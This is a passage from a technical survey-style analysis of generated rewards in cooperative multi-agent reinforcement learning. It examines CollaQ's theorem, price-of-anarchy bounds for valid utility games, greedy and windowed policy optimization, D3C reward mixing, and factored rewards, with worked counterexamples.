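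Lemma 3 applies this bound to an agent that ignores distant rewards. Let M be the number of reward sites, meaning state-action pairs with a positive reward, and let R_max be the largest reward that an agent can be assigned at any site. Setting every reward more than C steps from the agent to zero in its table changes the agent's value by at most γ^C · R_max · M. Zhang and colleagues point out that this bound is meaningful only if rewards are sparse, because there could otherwise be exponentially many distant sites.

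### The theorem and its construction

Call the best assignment R*. Theorem 1 says that for each agent i there is a reward table r̂ᵢ that depends only on the states of agent i and the teammates near it, and that belongs to a complete assignment R̂ satisfying the domination condition and

J(R̂) ≥ J(R*) − (γ^C + γ^D) · R_max · M · K.

C is again the distance within which rewards count as local. A site is local if it lies within C steps of agent i or of any teammate that agent i takes into account. The other teammates are remote, and D is the shortest distance from any of them to a local site.

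The construction starts with R* and reassigns to local agents any local rewards that R* gives to remote agents. Each transfer can only help the local agents, and it lowers the remote agents' value by at most γ^D · R_max, because they were at least D steps from the reward. There are at most M · K transfers, which accounts for the second half of the loss term.

Next, the local agents solve the assignment problem as though the remote agents did not exist. Without competition, they do at least as well as after the transfers. But their solution may include distant rewards that the remote agents also hold, so the construction sets those entries to zero. By Lemma 3, each of the at most K local agents loses at most γ^C · R_max · M. The final assignment R̂ combines the local agents' solution for local sites with the remote agents' original shares of remote sites, so the two groups' claims do not overlap.

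This construction needs non-negative rewards, because setting a negative entry to zero can break the domination condition. The transfers need them too, because a local agent that receives a negative reward may be worse off. If tables could contain negative entries, J would have no maximum. The designer could assign 1,001 to one agent and −1,000 to another, which would stay away from the site, and could then increase the size of both numbers without limit.

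The bound's usefulness depends heavily on the discount factor. Suppose there are three agents and five rewards, with R_max = 1 and C = D = 20. With γ = 0.9, the loss term is 2 × 0.9²⁰ × 15, or about 3.6. J can be at most 5 if each agent collects each reward at most once, so the theorem guarantees something only if J(R*) is above 3.6. With γ = 0.99, which Zhang and colleagues used in their StarCraft experiments, the loss term is about 24.5 and the theorem guarantees nothing. Distances would have to be about 210 steps to reduce the loss term to 3.6 again.

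There is also a trade-off between the distances C and D. If a remote agent is 40 steps from a local one and there may be rewards anywhere between them, C and D can both be 20. Raising D to 30 means lowering C to 10, and with γ = 0.9 the loss term grows to 5.9. Taking more teammates into account can increase both distances, but then each agent must learn a more complicated mapping from what it sees to its reward.

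Counting the losses more carefully gives a much tighter bound. Zhang and colleagues allow every agent to lose the full reward at every site, although the domination condition prevents them all from holding it at once. The agents' rewards at any one site add up to at most R_max, so the factor K is unnecessary. Each site is either local or remote, so it contributes to only one of the two parts of the loss. The total loss is therefore at most R_max · M times the larger of γ^C and γ^D. In the example, this bound is 0.6 with γ = 0.9 and 4.1 with γ = 0.99.

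If agents can collect rewards at every step, both bounds must be divided by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.9, the published loss term is then about 36, while the tighter bound gives 6.1. The maximum J is 30 for three agents that each collect at most 1 per step, so the published loss term exceeds it.

### Do the local solutions fit together?

The theorem gives a good complete assignment for each agent's table, but the assignment may differ between agents. In the construction for agent i, the remote agents keep rewards that come from the central solution R*. If every agent solves its own local problem, no agent has R*, and the proof doesn't show that the resulting tables together satisfy the domination condition.

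They can fail to do so even in the fruit example. Suppose the two agents are five steps apart and ignore each other, and rewards within C = 3 steps count as local. Agent 1 assigns itself the apple. In the corresponding complete assignment, agent 2 has the lemon and J is 1.71. Agent 2 finds both fruits within three steps and assigns itself both. In its complete assignment, agent 1 has nothing and J is 1.63. Each assignment is close to the best, but if the agents use the two tables together, both claim the apple. Their surrogate values then add up to 0.81 + 1.63 = 2.44, well above the attainable total of 1.71.

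The team still earns 1.71 in this case, because agent 1 gets to the apple first and agent 2's plan does no harm. The team would do worse if neither agent went for a fruit than if both did. This can happen when a single fruit lies midway between two agents that see each other. Giving it to either one is optimal, so each agent's solution may give it to the other. A shared rule for breaking ties would prevent this in this example, but agents that take different teammates into account may be solving different problems.

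The theorem also considers only one moment. Each value Vᵢ assumes that the agent's table stays fixed, but in the framework the tables change as the agents move. An agent might set off for one reward and then turn back for another, and the theorem does not bound the loss from such changes.

### From the objective to the team's return

Even if all the tables fit together, J(R̂) and J(R*) are both sums of separately optimal values, which a team often cannot achieve. The two robots at the doorway could take turns, but suppose two agents are in a corridor five cells long and too narrow for them to pass each other. Agent 1 must carry a parcel from the left end to the right end, agent 2 must carry one the other way, and each delivery earns a reward of 1. Alone, each agent would deliver in four steps, which is worth 0.9⁴ = 0.656 with γ = 0.9. The best assignment rewards each agent for its own delivery,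 so J(R*) = 1.31. When both agents are in the corridor, they block each other in the middle and receive no reward.

No joint policy could do better in this corridor. If a bay is added beside the cell next to agent 2's starting position, agent 2 can step into it, let agent 1 pass and then set off. The deliveries then take four and seven steps, and the team earns 0.656 + 0.478 = 1.13. But agents that follow their own optimal values still walk straight towards each other. Recomputing the assignment at each step doesn't help, since only agent 1 can deliver agent 1's parcel. Seeing farther doesn't help either, because the agents can see each other from the start and neither is remote. R̂ can be exactly as good as R*, with a J of 1.31 and a true return of zero.

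Applying the independence condition for subteams to single agents rules out such obstruction. *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation* (2024) uses a version of this condition. It defines a decomposable game as one in which the team reward is the sum of one independent reward per agent, and it also splits the transition probabilities between the agents.

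J must also not double-count shared rewards such as fruits, which can happen when the weights are below 1. If one agent can reach a fruit in two steps, another can reach it in three, and each weight is ½, J can total 0.81 + 0.729 = 1.54 for a fruit that earns the team 0.81. With weights of 1, J cannot exceed 0.81, because the agents' shares add up to at most the whole reward and neither agent collects its share before the first arrival.

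This reasoning gives the missing step under fairly strict conditions. The agents actually earn at least J if they all use one common assignment, the shares of each reward add up to at most that reward, no agent affects another's movements, and the team receives each reward when the first agent reaches it. Suppose also that the weights are all 1 and nothing happens by chance. The designer could then take the team's best joint policy and assign each reward to the agent that collects it under that policy. Each agent's optimal value would be at least what it collects there, so J(R*) is at least the most the team can earn. J(R*) also can't exceed that total, because the agents actually earn at least J(R*). The two are therefore equal, and a bound on J(R*) − J(R̂) also bounds the team's loss.

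When outcomes are random, J(R*) can be lower than the best value the team can achieve. Suppose two agents each have an independent 50% chance of reaching the only reward, which is worth 1. Sending both gives the team a 75% chance of getting it, but J(R*) is only 0.5, ignoring discounting, however the designer divides the reward. A policy could therefore come close to J(R*) and still be far from the best the team can do.

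Some tasks do not fit the framework because the reward depends on what two agents do at the same time. *Adaptive Value Decomposition with Greedy Marginal Contribution Computation* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot with two arms lifting a heavy object. The team receives R if both arms lift, −P if only one does and 0 if neither does. A table based on one arm's state and action cannot contain this reward, and the penalty is negative.

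The example also shows why such tasks are hard to learn. An arm that estimates the value of its actions without information about the other arm's choice has to average over what the other arm might do. If the other arm stays idle with probability p, lifting has the higher average value only if R/P is greater than (2p − 1)/(1 − p). Early in training, p is high because most actions are something other than lifting. With p = 0.9, the reward R has to be more than eight times the penalty P, or the arm will learn not to lift.

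### What the algorithm learns

Collaborative Q-learning, or CollaQ, never computes the assigned rewards. Finding R̂ would require solving the assignment problem, so Zhang and colleagues train a neural network to estimate the value of each action directly from what the agent observes. They split the estimate into two terms:

Qᵢ(oᵢ, aᵢ) = Q_alone(sᵢ, aᵢ) + Q_collab(oᵢ, aᵢ).

The first term depends only on the agent's own state and is supposed to be the value of the action if no teammates were present. The second depends on the full local observation oᵢ, including nearby teammates, and is supposed to be the difference they make to that value. Zhang and colleagues derive the split by expanding Qᵢ around the reward the agent would perceive if it were alone. But any quantity equals its value without teammates plus the difference they make, so the split is valid whether or not the theorem holds.

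Without a further constraint, the network could divide an action's value arbitrarily between what the agent achieves alone and its interaction with teammates. A value of 3 might be split into 5 alone and −2 for the interaction, or 0 and 3. The Multi-Agent Reward Attribution (MARA) loss constrains this split. During training, the program removes the teammates from the agent's observation and penalises the square of Q_collab's output, which pushes that output towards zero. The implementation also subtracts this output from the agent's estimate, so the interaction term is exactly zero when no teammates are in view.

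The rest of the training uses the team reward. As in an earlier method called QMIX, another network combines the agents' estimates into one estimate for the team, which never falls when an agent's own estimate rises. In the StarCraft II battles of *QMIX* (2018), the team receives 10 points for each enemy it kills and 200 for killing them all, scaled to a maximum of 20 per episode. CollaQ learns from a team reward of this kind, with no table of perceived rewards, no weights and no calculation of J. The theorem may have inspired the design, but it does not guarantee anything about the trained agents.

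### The experiments and what came later

Zhang and colleagues first tested CollaQ on their fruit-collecting task, in which some agents earn more than others for the same fruit. In their examples, an agent following Q_alone goes to the nearest fruit, while an agent following the full estimate goes to the fruit for which it earns the most. With five agents, CollaQ earned more than agents that learned independently, both in training and under a reward arrangement held out from training. QMIX did worse than random actions, which did reasonably well in this task.

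The main tests used the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of battles in which each agent controls one unit against the game's built-in opponent. Zhang and colleagues noticed that agents could memorise their roles from their fixed ID numbers. When they shuffled the IDs after training, QMIX's win rate in one battle fell from 95% to 50%, so for their main comparison they shuffled the IDs during training too. CollaQ beat QMIX in all six battles, by 26 percentage points on average. The abstract's figure of 40% is close to the average margin in the three hardest battles. CollaQ also beat QMIX in the three battles they tested with fixed IDs.

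Two further tests support the design of the network. Removing the MARA loss lowered win rates by 14 to 39 points in hard battles. CollaQ also did 17 to 47 points better than a network of similar size that added two estimates, each based on the full observation, so the gains did not come merely from a larger network. These results don't confirm the theorem, since StarCraft units can get in each other's way and often have to attack the same enemy together.

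CollaQ handled changes to the team better than QMIX. In one test, the team earned a bonus for keeping a particular unit alive, and after training the bonus moved to a unit that had never had it. In the MMM2 battle, the new unit survived 30% of the time with QMIX, 62% with CollaQ and 81% with a version of CollaQ that uses attention, which gives more weight to the most relevant teammates. The gains were smaller when units were swapped, added or removed, about 8 to 15 points for the version with attention.

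Later work casts doubt on how much of the advantage in ordinary battles came from the method. Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021) found in *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that details such as the optimiser, network size and length of exploration strongly affected the results of QMIX and its successors. The table compares win rates from the two papers.

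| Battle | QMIX, Zhang and colleagues | CollaQ | CollaQ with attention | QMIX, Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 marines against 6 | 66.3% | 81.9% | 80.0% | 84% |
| 8 marines against 9 | 78.0% | 92.2% | 96.4% | 84% |
| 10 marines against 11 | 81.1% | 91.3% | 97.5% | 98% |
| 10 mixed units against 12 (MMM2) | 36.6% | 79.7% | 84.7% | 98% |
| 2 colossi against 64 zerglings | 34.1% | 87.0% | 62.7% | 100% |
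| 27 marines against 30 | 19.1% | 41.4% | 50.6% | 56% |

In five of the six battles, QMIX did better in the later paper than either version of CollaQ did in the earlier one. After Hu and colleagues tuned QMIX for each battle, it won at least 90% of the time in all six. However, they did not test CollaQ, and they used the standard benchmark rather than shuffled IDs. QMIX's higher scores could therefore come from better tuning, an easier task, or both, but they do show that QMIX can score higher than it did in the first column.

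The benchmark was easier than it looked. *SMACv2* (2022) reports that algorithms had reached nearly perfect scores on it, and that policies whose only input was the number of steps since the start could still win some battles a fair share of the time. Such a policy cannot react to its teammates, so a high win rate is weak evidence that agents have learned to collaborate.

Reimplementing CollaQ gave mixed results. *CollaQ*, a documentation page for the reinforcement learning library DI-engine, lists scores from three training runs per battle alongside scores from another library, PyMARL. DI-engine's CollaQ scored 1 against PyMARL's 0.8 in one battle and 0.7 against 1 in another, and both scored 1 in the third.

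Researchers working on similar problems often left CollaQ out of their comparisons. For example, *RACA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) also aimed to help agents adapt to new teammates, using a graph of which agents can see each other. It compared its method with independent learning, QMIX and two other older methods, but not with CollaQ.

A later theorem, from *Multi-Agent Cooperation via Unsupervised Learning of Joint Intentions* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), gives the error when an agent ignores teammates it can't see. The paper splits the team reward into one part per agent. Each part depends only on that agent's observation and the actions of the agents it can see. The error for agent i is (2^(N − Kᵢ) − 1) · ε, where N is the number of agents, Kᵢ is the number that agent i can see, and ε is the expected reward from an interaction with agents out of view. With ten agents, the error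 is ε if an agent can see nine and 31ε if it can see five.

Zhang and colleagues derive the small influence of distant agents from discounting, whereas this theorem assumes it by treating ε as small. The theorem also concerns the reward at a single step and does not bound the loss in value when agents act on their parts. In practice, it is used to form groups. The method repeatedly picks the agent that can see the most ungrouped teammates and has the whole group follow an intention chosen from that agent's observation.

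## When do agents paid for their own contribution reach at least half the optimum?

A result from game theory guarantees that a team earns at least half the highest total it could attain if the team reward has diminishing returns, the generated rewards meet two conditions, and no agent can gain by changing only its own action. It doesn't matter how the agents arrived at their actions. This result is older than the theorem behind Collaborative Q-learning and concerns the team's true value, whereas that theorem compares sums of surrogate values, which a team may be unable to earn.

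### The price of anarchy and Vetta's conditions

Game theorists use the price of anarchy to measure how much a team loses when its members choose separately. For rewards, it is the highest attainable total divided by the team's total in the worst Nash equilibrium, as defined in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011). A price of 1 means that every equilibrium is optimal, and a price of 2 means that the worst one reaches half the highest attainable total. For costs, such as travel times, the ratio is inverted.

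*Nash Equilibria in Competitive Societies* (Vetta, 2002) bounded the price of anarchy for a class called valid utility games. Each agent i acts once, choosing a set xᵢ of things to cover, such as sites to watch, and the team value V depends only on the union of these sets. If x is the joint action and x₋ᵢ is the same joint action without agent i, then agent i's marginal contribution is V(x) − V(x₋ᵢ), the amount the team would lose if that agent did nothing.

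The half guarantee requires the following:

- V is never negative, and it is monotone, meaning that covering more never lowers it.
- V is submodular, meaning that an addition is worth no more when the team already covers more. A second camera on the same site, for example, adds nothing.
- Each agent's generated reward gᵢ is at least its marginal contribution.
- The generated rewards add up to at most V.

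The last requirement is the domination condition with every weight equal to 1. On its own it gives a floor, and the lower limit on each agent's reward turns that floor into a bound on the distance from the optimum. *Valid Utility Games with Information Sharing Constraints* (2022) points out that a designer can meet both requirements by setting each agent's reward to exactly its marginal contribution. If the agents join the team one at a time, the amounts they add sum to at most V. By submodularity, each agent adds at least as much when it joins as it would by joining last, so the marginal contributions also sum to at most V.

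### The proof

Let x be a Nash equilibrium and x* the best joint action. The proof imagines a doubled team that covers everything in both.

| Step | Why it holds |
|---|---|
| V(x*) ≤ V(x ∪ x*) | V is monotone |
| V(x ∪ x*) = V(x) + what x₁*, x₂*, …, xₙ* add to x, one after another | Arithmetic |
| … ≤ V(x) + Σ [V(xᵢ*, x₋ᵢ) − V(x₋ᵢ)] | V is submodular, so xᵢ* adds at least as much to the smaller set x₋ᵢ |
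| … ≤ V(x) + Σ gᵢ(xᵢ*, x₋ᵢ) | Each reward is at least the marginal contribution |
| … ≤ V(x) + Σ gᵢ(x) | x is an equilibrium, so no agent gains by switching to xᵢ* |
| … ≤ 2V(x) | The rewards add up to at most V |

The proof doesn't need a separate assumption that V is non-negative, because the other conditions imply it. If V is monotone, marginal contributions can't be negative, so the rewards can't be either. V is at least the sum of the rewards, so it is also non-negative.

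The table also covers conditions that hold only in part. If each agent receives at least a fraction γ of its marginal contribution, the sum of rewards in the fourth step needs a factor of 1/γ, and the guarantee becomes γ/(1 + γ), as *Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics* (2013) shows. For instance, if each agent receives half its marginal contribution, the team is guaranteed a third of the attainable total. If V is not monotone, the first step fails. *Performance Bounds for Nash Equilibria in Submodular Utility Systems with User Groups* (Liu, Chong and Pezeshki, 2016) notes that the guarantee of half the optimum then holds only up to an additive term that depends on V.

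The guarantee is stronger when actions overlap less. The curvature c of V is the largest fraction of an action's stand-alone value that overlap with other actions can remove. Vetta's bound improves to 1/(1 + c), which is 1/2 when overlap can remove all of an action's value (c = 1) and 1 when actions never overlap (c = 0).

A valid utility game may have no equilibrium in which every agent plays a fixed action, though it always has one in which agents may randomise. Learning agents may also cycle without settling. The proof still works if no agent would do better on average by switching to one fixed action, because that is the only property of equilibrium it uses. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues therefore obtain the same bound for the average performance of agents whose regret vanishes, where regret is the gap between what an agent earned and what its best fixed action would have earned.

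### Two agents and two sites

The bound of one half is the best possible under these conditions. Suppose agent 1 can cover site A or site B, agent 2 can cover only A, and each covered site is worth 1 to the team, whether one or both agents cover it. The team earns 2 if agent 1 covers B and agent 2 covers A. When both cover A, suppose the designer pays agent 1 the full value of 1 and agent 2 nothing. These rewards add up to the team value, and both marginal contributions are zero, so the conditions hold. Agent 1 would also receive 1 at B, so it has no reason to move, and the team can stay at half the attainable total.

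Rewarding each agent for its true marginal contribution removes this equilibrium. Agent 1 now receives 0 at A, because agent 2 already covers it, and 1 at B. This is a difference reward, a kind of factored reward, so agent 1's reward rises exactly when changing its action helps the team.

Choosing greedily in sequence can still give a poor result. If agent 1 chooses first and counts only the agents that have already chosen, A and B each add 1. It may pick A, after which agent 2 can add nothing and the team earns 1. The team would earn 2 if agent 2 chose first or if agent 1 had a second turn.

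Marginal contributions don't raise the guarantee above a half in general, though. Suppose there are four sites, with a and b worth 1 each and c and d worth 0.99 each. Agent 1 can cover either a alone or b and c together. Agent 2 can cover either b alone or a and d together. If they cover a and b, each contributes 1. If agent 1 switched, it would add only c, worth 0.99, because agent 2 already covers b. Likewise, agent 2 would add only d. Neither switches, so the team earns 2 out of a possible 3.98. Giving both agents the full team reward doesn't remove this equilibrium. An agent's marginal contribution differs from the team reward only by V(x₋ᵢ), which the agent can't affect, so the two rewards have the same equilibria.

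Splitting each site's value equally among the agents that cover it gets this team unstuck. Agent 1 would receive 0.5 for its share of b plus 0.99 for c, so it switches, and then agent 2 does too. But equal shares can also leave a team stuck below the optimum. If A is worth 2 and B is worth 0.99 in the two-site example, agent 1 prefers its share of A, worth 1, and the team earns 2 out of a possible 2.99. Agent 1 would have chosen B if it were paid its marginal contribution.

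A designer who knows more about the problem can compare such rules in advance. *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (2018) computes the price of anarchy for a class of submodular problems as the largest of a short list of numbers. With ten agents, the list has 55 entries for equal shares and 10 for marginal contributions. Other rules can guarantee more than half the optimum. *Tractable mechanisms for computing near-optimal utility functions* (2021) reports that the best rule for covering problems guarantees 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. It also constructs rules for a wider class of resource problems with curvature c that guarantee 1 − c/e, or about 82% when c = 0.5.

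### Why a ratio needs a true zero

A guaranteed fraction of the optimum means little if the zero point is arbitrary. Suppose the attainable total is 10, but the designer has raised every value by 100 to make them all positive, for instance by adding a constant to every reward. The guarantee is then half of 110, or 55, which is −45 on the original scale.

If total values are shifted up by k, a guarantee of a fraction α of the shifted optimum ensures only αV* − (1 − α)k in the original units, where V* is the best attainable total before the shift. With α = ½, the shift lowers the guarantee by k/2. A shift doesn't change a bound on the difference, such as "at most 0.3 below the optimum".

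The shift makes the conditions easier to meet. It doesn't affect monotonicity or submodularity, and it allows larger generated rewards that still add up to less than the team value. If some true values are negative, the original game cannot be a valid utility game, but the shifted one may be. The theorem then holds for the shifted game but may not give a useful guarantee for the original.

### Sequences of decisions

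Vetta's theorem covers a single joint choice. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Reward*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove a guarantee of half the optimum for n agents that act over H steps. Each agent has its own state, and the team reward at each step is a monotone submodular function of the agents' current states and actions, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and not discounted. In their example, a team of drones earns a reward for each distinct object in view.

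The main assumption is that transitions are independent, meaning that an agent's next state depends only on its own state and action. Drones may duplicate each other's work but can't block each other, so the assumption excludes cases like the doorway and the corridor.

Even so, finding the best joint policy is NP-hard with a single step, and ten drones with 100 positions each have 10²⁰ joint states. Greedy Policy Optimization, the method that Chen, Qian and colleagues propose, avoids the joint problem by handling the agents in order:

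1. Find the best policy for agent 1 as if it were alone, and fix it.
2. Work out how much agent 2 would add to the team reward, on average, by taking each action in each state at each step, given agent 1's policy.
3. Use these amounts as agent 2's generated rewards, find its best policy by working backwards from the last step, and fix that too.
4. Continue in the same way with the remaining agents.

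Because agent 2 can't influence agent 1, its generated reward depends only on its own state, its own action and the step, which makes its task an ordinary one for a single agent. Computing the averages exactly would take exponentially long for later agents, so the algorithm estimates them from simulated trajectories. If every estimate is within ε of the truth, the resulting joint policy π satisfies

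V(π) ≥ ½V(π*) − εnH,

where π* is the best joint policy. With ten agents, 20 steps, 100 states and five actions, keeping the last term to 1 with 99% confidence takes about 336,000 simulated trajectories per agent. The most the team could earn in this case is 20.

The proof again places two teams side by side, one following π and the other π*. The generated rewards add up to exactly the team's value, since each agent receives the value it adds to the agents before it. Each agent's policy is the best reply to the agents before it, so the agent would not earn more by imitating its counterpart in the optimal team. The proof uses this fact in place of the equilibrium.

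Independence makes such imitation possible. Under the optimal policy, a drone may react to where the others are. A drone that sees only its own position can still choose each action, in each position and at each step, as often as its counterpart under the optimal policy does there. Because its movements depend only on its own position and action, it also visits each position as often as its counterpart. The greedy agents therefore need no communication while acting, even though the guarantee compares them with a team that communicates perfectly.

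When the transition probabilities are unknown, a second algorithm estimates them from experience, adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried, and recomputes the greedy policies before each episode. Chen, Qian and colleagues bound its total shortfall below half the optimum over T episodes. Up to logarithmic factors, the bound grows like

S²AH³n² + H²nS√(AT),

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions for one agent. The average shortfall per episode therefore tends to zero, and for large T the cost grows only in proportion to the number of agents. But the bound says little about realistic amounts of training. In the example above, half the optimum is at most 10 per episode, so the shortfall can't exceed 10T in any case. The bound falls below that only after more than 100 billion episodes, even ignoring its constants and all but one logarithm.

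### Rewards that depend on whole trajectories

In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards*, Zolfimoselo, Geroliminis and Kamgarpour (2026) let the team's total reward be a monotone submodular function of where and when the agents visit. Transitions are still independent. In their example, drones monitor traffic on a grid of roads. Seeing a road for the first time earns its full value w, and seeing it again after ℓ steps earns w(1 − e^(−βℓ)), where β sets how fast the old information goes out of date. A reward computed separately at each step cannot reflect that a second look at the same road a minute later is worth little.

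This problem is much harder because, even for one agent, no fast algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the optimum for all such rewards under standard complexity assumptions. Zolfimoselo and colleagues therefore measure how much the distant past matters, using the pre-window curvature cₘ. This is the largest fraction by which visits more than m steps old can reduce what a current visit adds. In the traffic example, cₘ = e^(−β(m+1)) for any memory shorter than the whole task.

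Running the earlier greedy algorithm unchanged with rewards that look back m steps doesn't work, because adding an agent can lower their total. Suppose a road recovers a quarter of its value after one step and 7/16 after two, and the algorithm looks back one step. Agent 1 sees the road at times 0 and 2. Its true reward is 1 + 7/16, about 1.44, but the algorithm counts 2 because the first visit is too old to reduce the value of the second. If agent 2 sees the road at time 1, the true total rises to 1.5, while the algorithm's total falls from 2 to 1.5. The doubled-team argument then fails, because its first step requires that adding agents never lowers the total.

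Their algorithm, Greedy Windowed Policy Optimization (GWPO), rewards each agent for what it adds to the complete trajectories of the agents before it, together with its own last m visits. The only thing it forgets is the agent's own older visits. This can overstate the agent's contribution, so the generated rewards may add up to more than the team's value, but to no more than 1/(1 − cₘ) times it. Putting this into the last step of the proof gives V* ≤ V + V/(1 − cₘ), or

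V ≥ (1 − cₘ)/(2 − cₘ) · V*,

minus an allowance for sampling error. If rewards simply add up over time, cₘ is zero and the fraction is one half again.

| Recovery rate β | Memory m | Pre-window curvature | Guaranteed fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.905 | 8.7% |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.670 | 24.8% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.670 | 24.8% |
| 0.4 | 3 | 0.202 | 44.4% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.449 | 35.5% |
| 0.8 | 3 | 0.041 | 49.0% |

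Because the fruits never come back, the curvature is 1 for any memory shorter than the whole task, and the guarantee is zero. Remembering everything restores the guarantee of half the optimum, but the number of histories to consider grows exponentially with the length of the task. This growth is not a problem in the small example with the apple and the lemon. Agent 1, planning alone, expects 1.466 for collecting both fruits. Agent 2 then receives a reward only for getting the lemon sooner, worth 0.90 − 0.656 = 0.244. Together they earn 1.71, the attainable total.

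Zolfimoselo and colleagues tested GWPO on a 20 × 20 grid over 20 steps. It achieved higher returns than the earlier greedy algorithm whenever roads took time to recover, and longer memory helped most when recovery was slow. They also compared it with Submodular Policy Optimization, which trains a neural network to control the whole team. The table shows returns for β = 0.4 and m = 3, divided by the combined value of all roads. For the neural method, it gives the better result of two versions in each case.

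| Drones | GWPO | Neural method, same computing time | Neural method, 20 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.248 | 0.255 | 0.258 |
| 6 | 0.669 | 0.675 | 0.710 |
| 10 | 1.031 | 1.025 | 1.084 |
| 15 | 1.443 | 1.329 | 1.478 |
| 20 | 1.808 | 1.632 | 1.826 |
| 30 | 2.445 | 2.178 | 2.321 |

The greedy method has the advantage in large teams, where learning a policy for all agents at once becomes slow. The neural method did better in small teams, so GWPO was not optimal there. With six drones, GWPO earned at most 94% of the attainable total.

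The theorem may have guaranteed nothing in this test. To save computing time, the experiments used few simulated trajectories, about 165 for six drones by the paper's formula. With so few, the theorem deducts 0.80 from the attainable total for sampling error before taking the guaranteed fraction, so it guarantees something only if that total is above 0.80. The best return either method found was 0.71. A thousand times as many trajectories would reduce the deduction to about 0.025, and when Zolfimoselo and colleagues tried that, the return hardly changed.

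### Agents that mix their rewards

In *D3C*, Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2022) propose letting agents adjust the generated rewards during training instead of fixing them in advance. Each agent starts with its own loss (a negative reward), and the group's loss is the sum of these. Each agent then chooses how to divide its loss among all the agents, including itself. One agent might end up minimising 0.9 of its own loss plus 0.3 of a second agent's and 0.5 of a third's. Because every agent divides up exactly 100% of its loss, the total stays the same.

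The aim is to lower the price of anarchy, but computing that price requires both the optimum and the worst equilibrium. Gemp and colleagues therefore consider only the short line between the agents' current joint strategy and the one after their next learning step. For a small enough step Δt, and up to an error of order Δt², they prove that the price of anarchy on this line is at most the largest value, over agents, of

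1 + Δt · max(0, d(log fᵢ)/dt + ‖∇fᵢ‖²/(μ̄fᵢ)).

Here fᵢ is agent i's mixed loss, ∇fᵢ is its gradient with respect to the agent's own strategy, and μ̄ is a constant the user chooses. To lower this bound, an agent keeps its mixture while its loss is falling and changes it when the loss rises. In reinforcement learning, where these derivatives are usually unavailable, each agent tries a random change to its mixture for a while and moves the opposite way if its return drops.

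The formula divides by the loss, so losses must be positive. To allow negative losses, Gemp and colleagues replace the ratio with a difference in the learning rule, so the rule no longer follows the proved bound exactly. The bound is also local, so a low value along one short line doesn't rule out a bad equilibrium elsewhere.

The clearest experiment with D3C has four drivers on a small road network. Each commute takes 65 minutes without a certain shortcut. When the shortcut is available, every driver saves time by taking it, whatever the others do, and all four commutes take 80 minutes. The price of anarchy is 80/65, or about 1.23. This ratio also depends on where zero is set, since counting only the minutes beyond 60 would make it 20/5 = 4. Drivers that each minimised their own time settled at 80 minutes, while those using D3C came close to the optimum of 65 on average. In Cleanup, a game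 in which five agents eat apples that grow only if someone cleans the river, agents using D3C earned more than selfish learners. The D3C agents took turns at cleaning, whereas agents trained on the group's total reward split into three that ate and two that cleaned.

Mixing the group's total into each agent's reward can leave the worst case unchanged or make it worse. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues studied agents that give a weight α to the group's total and 1 − α to their own payoff. In valid utility games, the price of anarchy stays at 2 for any weights. *Bounding the Inefficiency of Altruism Through Social Contribution Games* (2013) gives a short proof of this, which works because replacing all the rewards by marginal contributions produces another valid utility game. In traffic games where delays grow linearly with the number of users, the price of anarchy is (5 + 4α)/(2 + α) if all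 agents share the same α, so it rises from 2.5 for selfish agents to 3 for fully altruistic ones. An altruistic driver may refuse a switch that would help itself but delay others, so more joint choices become stable, including some bad ones. Some good ones also become stable, and the bound on the best equilibrium improves from twice the optimal total delay to the optimum itself.

### When agents need each other

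All the guarantees of at least half the optimum depend on diminishing returns. They fail when contributions are complements, so that one agent's action is worth more because of another's. Suppose each of two agents can either do a small job worth 1 or help lift a crate, which is worth 100 if both lift and nothing if only one does. If both do small jobs, the team's total is 2. An agent that switched to lifting alone would contribute 0 instead of 1, so neither switches, and the team stays at 2% of the optimum. Increasing the crate's value can make this percentage arbitrarily small.

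The argument fails at the step that uses submodularity. That step requires an agent's optimal action to add at least as much to the current team as it would to a larger one, but lifting adds nothing until the other agent lifts too. The conditions on rewards also conflict. When both lift, each agent's marginal contribution is 100, since the team would earn nothing without it, and rewarding both in full would require 200 when the crate is worth only 100. If they split the 100 equally, each receives half its marginal contribution. If returns were diminishing, rewards of that size would still guarantee a third of the attainable total.

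Partial complementarity weakens a guarantee more gradually. *Effective Policy Learning for Multi-Agent Online Coordination Beyond Submodular Objectives* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies teams that choose actions repeatedly while conditions change and that can communicate over a network. It assumes that an action adds at least α times as much to a smaller group as to a larger one. Its algorithms guarantee a fraction 1 − e^(−α) of the best possible reward, minus some reward lost while learning. This fraction is 63% for α = 1, which is ordinary submodularity, 39% for α = 0.5, 10% for α = 0.1, and zero for the crate, where α = 0.

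Greedy choice in sequence fails in the same way, because lifting adds nothing when the first agent does it alone. Mixing rewards doesn't help either, because even if both agents care only about the team's total, an agent that leaves its small job while the other agent stays lowers that total from 2 to 1. The agents can do better only if they can switch together. *Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics* considers equilibria from which no group of agents can gain by switching jointly, and describes games in which these equilibria always reach a constant fraction of the optimum, although ordinary equilibria can be arbitrarily bad.

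## When do generated rewards leave the team's best policies unchanged?

Generated rewards can predict the team's value badly and still lead to the team's best policies, as long as they rank policies in the same order as the team reward does. Two ways to keep this order are to subtract from the team reward something the agent cannot influence, and to add rewards that cancel out over time. Both methods are sound, but their proofs rely on conditions that are easy to break, and some published guarantees don't meet them.

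### Subtracting what an agent cannot influence

*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, an early survey of teams of learning agents, defines a factored reward as one that benefits the overall system whenever it increases. *COSAC* gives a formal version. Write a and a′ for two actions of agent i, and a₋ᵢ for the actions of its teammates. The generated reward gᵢ is factored if, for every choice of these actions,

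sign[gᵢ(a, a₋ᵢ) − gᵢ(a′, a₋ᵢ)] = sign[R(a, a₋ᵢ) − R(a′, a₋ᵢ)].

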